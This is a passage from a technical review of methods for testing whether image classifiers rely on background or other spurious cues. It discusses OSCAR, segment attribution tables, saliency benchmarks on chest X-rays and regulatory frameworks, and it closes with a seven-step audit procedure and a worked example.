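The researchers tested OSCAR on networks trained on data in which the label was strongly associated with an attribute. For the faces and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 training images went against the association. The table gives the partial correlations for Grad-CAM maps.

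| Images | Label | Attribute | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, photographs of faces | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ADNI, brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | not tested |

The correlations fell when the researchers weakened the association in the training data. When 40% of the images went against the association, the correlations were negative for CelebA and near zero for CheXpert. This is better evidence than the high values in the table, because it shows that the measure responds to how the network was trained. An alternative check on the networks' inner features was much worse at telling the biased network from the balanced one. A simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the features of the biased ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.98, and from those of the balanced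 network with an AUC of 0.97, even though the balanced network depended less on gender.

OSCAR also maps how much each block contributes to the partial correlation. The researchers used these maps to weaken the suspicious blocks inside the network and strengthen those it shared with the baseline model. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, accuracy on the worst-served combination of hair colour and gender rose from 21% to 75%. When they moved the same weights to random places, accuracy averaged 21%, so the location of the blocks mattered to the network's output. On CheXpert, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% with ResNet-50 and fell slightly with InceptionV3, so the X-ray maps have much less support.

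The p-values need some caution because shuffling treats the blocks as independent, while a Grad-CAM map is smooth. If software enlarges a grid of 7 × 7 cells and an auditor divides the result into 256 blocks, there are still at most 49 independent values. A correlation of about 0.12 would be significant at the 5% level with 256 independent blocks, but with 49 it would have to be about 0.28. Correlations near 0.9 are significant either way, but a weak one could be wrongly counted as significant.

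An auditor also has to name the attribute in advance, label it in the images and train two more networks. OSCAR can therefore examine a suspected cue but can't be expected to find one that nobody has thought of. Even a high partial correlation shows only that two networks highlight similar places, and OSCAR's developers describe the evidence as correlational.

### Cues that move

If every photograph has the photographer's signature in one corner, and each of the four corners is used equally often, the signature makes any given corner rank highly in at most a quarter of the photographs. It therefore has little effect on any of OSCAR's median ranks, even if it is the most salient region in every image.

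Hinns and Martens make a similar objection to SpRAy. It groups maps by where the saliency lies, so a watermark that appears in different places in different images would end up in several groups, as the tag on the horse images did. Their segment attribution tables avoid this by averaging saliency over named parts of the image, wherever those parts appear.

Some parts are missing from some images, so the tables need a rule for averaging their saliency. Relative aggregation averages only over the images that contain the part, while absolute aggregation counts its saliency as zero in the rest. Suppose a signature appears in 20 of 100 photographs, with an average saliency of 5 in those 20, and reeds appear in all 100 with an average of 2. The signature ranks above the reeds under relative aggregation (5 to 2) but below them under absolute aggregation (1 to 2). An auditor looking for rare cues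 should therefore use relative aggregation or report both.

In their experiment with horses and zebras, Hinns and Martens varied the share of zebra training images that had a watermark. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence from a share of about 15%, but accuracy on images with and without watermarks didn't differ much until the share exceeded 25%. At the highest shares the difference reached 50 percentage points, because the network classified every animal with a watermark as a zebra and every other animal as a horse.

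The method's weak point is that the segmentation model looks only for parts the user lists. In this experiment, the researchers had listed "watermark" themselves. If nobody had thought of the copyright tag, it would have had no row in the table, though it could still have shown up in SpRAy's groups. The segmentation model could also miss a listed part or outline it badly.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues modified OSCAR. They argue that averages over a dataset hide cues that occur only in some images, so they calculate the partial correlation separately for each image. This gives two maps per image, one of the blocks that the test and attribute models share and one of the blocks that the test and baseline models share. They then sort the pairs of maps into recurring patterns, usually eight, and an image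 can combine several of them.

They tested this on five datasets, including composites of birds on land and water backgrounds. For the birds, the blocks shared with the baseline model were mostly in the centre, where the bird usually is, while those shared with the attribute model were spread widely. The patterns also helped to locate errors. When the researchers ranked half of the test images by each pattern's error rate on the other half, the top 20% contained considerably more than 20% of the errors. But an auditor who knows the labels and backgrounds could compare the error rates of groups such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the patterns are more useful for showing where in those images to look.

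Masking tests supported the maps of relevant evidence better than the maps of suspicious blocks. The researchers covered 32 of 256 blocks in each bird image. For ResNet-50, which started at 89.1% accuracy, the changes were:

| Blocks covered | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared with the baseline model | −26.5 points |
| Random | −8.7 points |
| Shared with the attribute model | +1.3 points |

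However, covering the suspicious blocks didn't make the network fairer. The accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of bird and background grew by 1.7 points. One likely reason is that the rest of the background was still visible. To remove the effect of a lake, an auditor has to replace all of it.

A high score on these maps can also mean that both networks rank a block much lower than the baseline model predicts, the opposite of what a viewer would expect. The score is the product of the two networks' standardised differences from that prediction, so two differences of −2 give a score of 4, just as two differences of 2 do. Achara and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading the scores as causal evidence. OSCAR's original maps use the same product.

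### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers often compare a saliency map with the area a specialist would point to. Saporta and colleagues (2022) did this for seven methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Grad-CAM generally located diseased areas best, but all seven did significantly worse than radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

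Poor overlap between a saliency map and a finding can come from the network, the saliency method or both. If a network detects pneumonia from a laterality marker, a faithful map will highlight the marker and score badly. A coarse map can also score badly when the network uses the lung correctly. For example, if a network reduces a 224 × 224 pixel X-ray to a final grid of 7 × 7 cells, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A map that highlights exactly the cell containing a 16 × 16 pixel finding then has an IoU of 256/1,024, or 25%.

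The pattern in Saporta and colleagues' results fits both explanations. Coarse maps are likely to locate small findings poorly, but small findings may also be harder for the networks to recognise, leading them to rely on other evidence. The link with confidence suggests that the networks cause at least part of the problem, though easy cases could also produce that link. A third possibility is that the networks use a valid sign of the disease outside the radiologist's outline.

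A saliency map can overlap well with the correct region without depending on the network at all. The heart is in about the same place on every chest X-ray, so a map that always highlighted that place would score well for an enlarged heart.

An auditor can separate these explanations by editing the X-ray inside and outside the outline. If erasing the finding lowers the score and changes elsewhere have little effect, a map that highlights the edges is misleading. If erasing the finding has no effect on the score but changing the edges does, the map is accurate and the network is relying on the wrong part of the image. Such edits are hard to make realistic, which is probably one reason researchers so often measure only overlap.

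### People reading the maps

The wolf and husky classifier is among the most famous examples of context reliance, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built it to be bad rather than finding the fault in a classifier already in use. For *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, they trained it on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

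They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing LIME maps of the photographs. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

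| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The improvement is large, but the maps may not account for all of it. Every student saw the photographs twice, and no group took the second look without maps. The two errors were also a strong hint, which 12 students had noticed before they saw the maps. Most importantly, the study had no good classifier for comparison, so a student who distrusted every classifier would have done perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem in their later study by including a clean network.

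In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues did include a comparison, using text instead of images. Participants saw explanations from two classifiers side by side and were asked to choose the one that would work better in the real world. The worse classifier had higher accuracy on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower accuracy on new documents (57.3% against 69.0%). Most participants chose the better one. This task is easier than an audit because participants had two classifiers to compare, and an auditor often has only one.

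Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared people who saw LRP maps with people who didn't. The maps helped participants name some of the features that a network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

### What the successful audits had in common

The copyright tag, the padded borders and the laterality markers were easy to edit because they had clear outlines or known positions, so an auditor could remove or replace them without touching the object. In each case the researchers also had something to compare the result with: a second classifier, several kinds of padding or a thousand random patches. They also had access to the training data, so they could check that the cue was associated with the label.

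A pond has few of these advantages, so the successes with tags and markers are weak evidence that a saliency map would reveal a classifier's reliance on a pond, or that an auditor could confirm it as easily.

Published cases also overstate how often maps are right. An auditor has little to publish if the maps revealed nothing, or if changing a suspicious highlighted region had no effect. Suppose maps raise a suspicion in 20 of 50 audits, edits confirm 5 of those suspicions, and only those 5 cases are published. Readers will see a method that was right every time, although three quarters of its warnings were false. They also won't learn how many of the other 30 classifiers relied on something the maps failed to highlight.

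The aeroplane borders are a rare documented miss, known only because the same researchers re-examined the classifier with a better tool. Planted-cue experiments use artificial cues, but they give more reliable error rates because their results include the failures. Auditors could make field cases equally informative by reporting every region that looked suspicious on a map, including those that turned out not to matter.

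## Checks to require before a saliency map is used in an audit

Before citing a saliency map as evidence, an auditor should repeat most of the experiments above on the classifier being audited. The seven-step procedure below puts them in order. Several of the steps come from published proposals, but the combination is new, so nobody has yet tested whether auditors who follow it reach better conclusions.

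### What the published frameworks cover

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose four criteria for explanations in medical devices. All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices. The criteria are:

- consistency, meaning that the explanation changes little under small variations such as noise or a slight rotation
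- plausibility, meaning that it agrees with what an expert would point to
- fidelity, which is their word for faithfulness
- usefulness, meaning that it helps clinicians do their task better or faster.

A saliency method has to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before clinicians assess its usefulness. A scorecard then lists the results, along with the method's intended users, task and known failures.

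As a demonstration, the researchers compared two relatives of Grad-CAM, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, on a network that finds lesions in synthetic mammograms. They used 150 images, half with a lesion. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably changed the maps, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network to see how much each contributes, matched the true lesion locations much better than Eigen CAM did.

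The framework from Lago and colleagues tests plausibility before fidelity, which is a problem for an audit of context reliance. If a network relies on a hospital tag, a correct map of it fails the plausibility test and never reaches the fidelity test. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that such a map can be faithful to a flawed classifier, and they recommend evaluating the two criteria independently, but their sequence would still filter it out. An auditor can report plausibility but shouldn't reject a map for low plausibility. The framework also leaves the thresholds to each application.

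The ten items in Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist cover the model and the output being explained, the features and display, the baseline, the rule for missing features, the path or sampling design, the mathematical properties of the method, the approximation error, randomisation tests, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes. One of their examples of a complete report, for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, gives a blurred baseline, 200 steps, an integration error below 1%, a passed randomisation test, a maximum sensitivity of 0.18 and an insertion score of 0.74.

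Those details would let another researcher reproduce the map, but not determine whether the classifier relies on backgrounds. None of the ten items requires changing the context and measuring the output. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an adopted standard.

They recommend computing the measures with Quantus, an open-source toolkit. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) sort its measures into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic properties. The toolkit had 27 measures at publication and now has more than 35, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software.

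A good score in some of these categories can count against a map in an audit. Complexity measures give better scores to maps that highlight few pixels, so a correct map of a classifier that relies on a whole pond would score badly. Localisation measures have the same problem as plausibility if the region of interest is the bird. Hedström and colleagues also warn that results can depend heavily on settings, such as the colour that replaces deleted pixels.

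Scaling a saliency map can change its context share. Version 0.3.0 of Quantus changed the default scaling because the old one treated positive and negative values differently, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*. Suppose a map gives the duck 4 and the pond −1, so the context share is 20%. If software scales positive and negative values separately to a maximum size of 1, the values become 1 and −1 and the share becomes 50%. An auditor should therefore calculate the share from the unscaled map and report the software version.

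### Whether regulators require these checks

Elangovan and Ting write that recent FDA guidance requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk. They cite the agency's final guidance of August 2025 on predetermined change control plans. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it explains how a manufacturer can get planned updates to AI software authorised in advance, which is a different subject from testing a saliency map. Elangovan and Ting propose that manufacturers name their saliency method when they apply for approval and revalidate it after any change. This would be sensible, but it is a recommendation to regulators, not a current rule.

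A broader FDA document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a January 2025 draft labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Not for Implementation", so it can't require any of these checks. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents. The framework by Lago and colleagues is research by FDA staff, not agency policy.

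None of these documents makes the checks below a legal requirement in the United States. An auditor has to look up technical standards and rules elsewhere, such as the European Union's AI Act, for the product and country concerned.

### The seven steps

| Step | What to run | What to report | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim as a context effect | Nothing yet | Context, replacement, output, images, and the smallest effect that matters | If any of these is missing, no result can refute the claim |
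| 2. Fix the settings | Nothing yet | Class, baseline, layer, treatment of signs, object outlines, and any later change | If the auditor chose settings after seeing maps, the result is exploratory |
| 3. Randomise the weights | Context share of the trained classifier and of at least 19 random copies | All the shares, the context's area, and the p-value | The share may come from the image and architecture alone |
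| 4. Rehearse with a planted cue | The same analysis on networks that rely on a similar cue and on networks that don't | Detection and false-alarm rates, with intervals | A highlight does not separate reliant from clean networks |
| 5. Repeat | Small input changes, new random seeds, retrained networks | A separate range and interval for each | The claim holds for fewer images or networks than the auditor assumed |
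| 6. Use a second method | A method from a different family, with its own random copies | Both shares and any known reason for a difference | The conclusion depends on the choice of method |
| 7. Change the context | The classifier on images with a new context, and on control edits | Changes in score, label and accuracy, with intervals | Without an effect beyond the controls, the claim has no support, whatever the map looks like |

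An auditor who can easily replace the context should do so right after writing down the claim. The checks on the map are necessary only if the audit report will cite the map as evidence.

**Stating the claim.** The claim that a classifier uses the background is testable if it specifies a minimum effect, for example that putting waterbirds on land lowers accuracy by at least two percentage points compared with putting them on other water. The minimum is needed because a large enough set of photographs can reveal an effect too small to affect anyone. None of the frameworks above includes this step, though Zhou and colleagues come close when they note that developers who know of a possible artefact in advance can compare predictions on images with and without it.

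**Fixing the settings.** Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers most of these settings but only requires the auditor to disclose them. Deciding on them in advance is stricter. Two baselines, three layers and two treatments of signs give 12 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a false positive, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

Maps from similar settings tend to agree, so the real figure is probably lower, but an auditor who reports only the most striking map still misleads the reader. An auditor with no good reason to prefer one baseline can name two or three in advance and report the results for all. *LAYER* (2025), a study of which tissue layers are associated with a type of low back pain, specified in advance which sign and p-value would count as a positive result.

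**Randomising the weights.** The same study gave its network random weights and recalculated the saliency of each tissue layer, which is close to recalculating a context share. However, it counted a significant drop in average saliency as success. If saliency falls from 6 to 0.6 on the duck and from 4 to 0.4 on the pond, the average drops by 90% but the context share stays at 40%. An auditor whose claim depends on the context share therefore has to compare the shares before and after randomisation.

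The number of random copies also matters because it limits how low the p-value can be. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* (2026) repeated its randomisation three times. With three copies, the p-value can't be lower than 1/4, even if the trained network has the highest share. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026) uses the region's area as the value to expect from an uninformative map, but the area can't replace the random copies.

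If the auditor also compares whole maps, the similarity score needs a reference value from the same method and images. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) used two reference values, and the lower was the agreement between maps of different images from the same class. For the upper one, the researchers trained 25 versions of the final layer and measured the agreement between maps from two halves of that set. If the score stays near the upper value after the weights are randomised, the map doesn't respond to the weights.

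**Rehearsing.** One network that relies on a planted cue and one that doesn't are the minimum, and they show only that the method can work. If one clean network produces no false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 95% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). With no false alarms among $n$ clean networks, the limit is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

or about 14% for 20 networks. This step follows Zhou and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues.

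The auditor should repeat the measurement under different conditions, because each source of variation limits a different claim. If small changes to a photograph shift its context share a lot, the auditor shouldn't use that photograph's map as an illustration. If new random seeds shift it, the method needs more samples. If retraining shifts it, the auditor should limit the conclusion to the classifier tested. Sengupta and colleagues offer an optional score that combines several kinds of change, but the auditor should avoid it because it hides which kind caused the problem.

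A repeatability check can't replace a randomisation test. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one of the study's four criteria. XRAI's maps were the most similar across two separately trained pneumonia networks (SSIM 0.84). But XRAI failed the randomisation test, because its maps for a trained and a random network were more alike than the maps of two different X-rays typically were. Its repeatability may therefore reflect the X-rays more than anything the networks learned.

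**Using a second method.** Elangovan and Ting want journals and conferences to require at least two mathematically different methods. However, their example pair, pixel-wise and pooled gradients, consists of two variants of Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients and occlusion would be a better pair. If two methods disagree, that doesn't show which one is wrong.

An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on context by changing the context, for example by replacing a pond with a meadow. If a control edit, such as swapping in a different pond, changes the output as much as the meadow does, the edit itself may be responsible. A finding of no effect applies only to the replacements the auditor tried.

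### Thresholds without validation

The numerical thresholds in this literature are mostly conventions. None of the thresholds below comes from a study that tested whether maps meeting it lead auditors to correct conclusions.

| Threshold | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM of 0.5 between maps of separately trained networks | Arun and colleagues | Midpoint between 0 and 1 |
| Spurious score above 0.85 for reliant networks and below 0.1 for clean ones | Adebayo and colleagues | Researchers' choice |
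| SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, above 0.75 high | Adebayo and colleagues | Heuristic from earlier work |
| Cosine similarity below 0.1 after randomisation | Sarpong and Commey, in an example | No reason given |
| p-value below 0.05 | *LAYER* and many others | General statistical convention |

The cosine threshold comes from an example about credit risk and may not suit image classifiers. A sound saliency method with smooth, positive maps could fail it, because such maps tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway. Where possible, an auditor should replace a fixed threshold with a value measured on the classifier under audit, as Arun and colleagues did for randomisation. They required the maps of the trained and random networks to be less alike than the maps of 50 random pairs of images were on average.

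### A worked audit

All numbers in this example are invented. An auditor suspects that the bird classifier relies on the type of background. The written claim is that accuracy is at least two percentage points lower when birds are moved to the other type of background than when they are moved to another background of the same type. The test set has 1,000 photographs, half of them showing waterbirds, and the context fills 65% of the pixels on average.

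| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Context share, trained classifier | 71% |
| Context share, 19 random copies | 68% on average; three copies at 71% or more |
| Rehearsal: share above 70% | 12 of 20 reliant networks, 8 of 20 clean ones |
| Context share, ten retrained networks | 60% to 78%, average 69% |
| Context share, second method | 40% |
| Accuracy, new background of the same type | 92% |
| Accuracy, new background of the other type | 88% |

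The 71% share gives no good evidence that training moved saliency to the background. It is six points above the context's share of the area, and after correcting for area, the average context pixel has 1.32 times the saliency of the average bird pixel. But with random weights, the average share is 68%, which already gives a ratio of 1.14. Three of the 19 random copies reach 71% or more, so the p-value is (1 + 3)/20, or 0.20.

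Resampling the photographs might give an interval of 69% to 73% for the trained classifier. This excludes 68%, but it is not enough to call the difference significant, because the interval does not include the variation among the random copies.

The rehearsal leads to a similar conclusion. A share above 70% occurs in 60% of the reliant networks and 40% of the clean ones. For an auditor who gave context reliance a 10% chance beforehand, this result raises the probability only to

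$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4} \approx 14\%$$

The retrained networks don't contradict the 71%, which describes one classifier, but they rule out a general statement such as "networks trained on these photographs put more than 70% of their saliency on the background". With a standard deviation of six points, the next retrained network's background share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 83%.

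Under the second method, the average context pixel has only 0.36 times the saliency of a bird pixel, so the two methods disagree about which matters more. The auditor has to measure the background's share in random copies under this method before interpreting the 40%. If that share were 30%, training would have moved saliency towards the background, so the 40% isn't evidence that the classifier ignores the background.

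The background swap gives a much clearer answer. Suppose 58 photographs go from a correct label to a wrong one when the type of background changes, and 18 go the other way. The net loss is 40 photographs, or four points. If $b$ and $c$ are these two counts and $n$ is the number of photographs, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{76 - 1.6}}{1000} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

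The 95% interval for the loss runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points, which is above the two-point minimum. Both sets of images contain pasted birds, so cutting and pasting alone doesn't explain the difference. If accuracy on the original photographs was 95%, comparing them with the images that have the other type of background would have suggested a loss of seven points, but three of those points are also lost when the new background is of the same type.

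The auditor can conclude that this classifier relies on the type of background in these composites, and that this reliance lowers accuracy by about four points. The auditor doesn't need the saliency maps to reach this conclusion. Every context share in the table could have been the same even if the swap hadn't lowered accuracy.

The auditor can't conclude that the classifier relies more on the background than on the bird, that 71% of the decision comes from the background, or that the maps confirmed the problem. The auditor would have to repeat the swap on the retrained networks before saying that the training photographs teach networks to use the background. The average loss isn't enough to judge how serious the problem is, because it could combine a loss of eight points for waterbirds with none for landbirds. The auditor should therefore report the two classes separately.

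### What each outcome permits

Using a saliency map to generate a hypothesis requires the least evidence, because a wrong guess wastes only an image edit. Using one to confirm that a classifier relies on a known visible cue requires comparing the classifier's output with and without the cue, because the map may highlight a cue the classifier doesn't rely on.

An audit that ranks models by context reliance must test every model with the same image edits. The comparison by Moayeri and colleagues suggests that context shares are a poor substitute for these tests. Two models can lose the same number of points on different photographs, so the audit report should list the images and contexts used to produce the ranking.

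Whatever these checks show, an auditor cannot certify that a classifier uses no spurious cue. Maps can miss cues, some cues have no specific location in the image, and each edit tests only what the auditor thought to change. An auditor can certify only that a particular change had no effect larger than a stated size on a particular set of images.

| Outcome of the checks | Generate a hypothesis | Confirm a known visible cue | Rank models by context reliance | Certify that no spurious cue is used |
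|---|---|---|---|---|
| A map without any checks | Yes, as a guess | No | No | No |
| Context share no higher than on random copies | Yes, but with no support from the share | No | No | No |
| Share above random copies and stable, but no rehearsal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Share passes every map check, including a rehearsal with a similar cue, but no change of context | Yes | Only as a probability based on the rehearsal | No | No |
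| Methods disagree, and no change of context | Yes, for the regions where they differ | No | No | No |
| Changing the context has an effect beyond the controls | Yes, about which part of the context matters | Yes, for this classifier, these images and this replacement | Only with the same edits on every model | No |
| Changing the context has no measurable effect | Yes, about other cues | No; report the largest effect the interval allows | Only with the same edits on every model | No |
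| The same edits on several models show clear differences | Yes | Yes, for each model with an effect beyond the controls | Yes, for the contexts tested | No |
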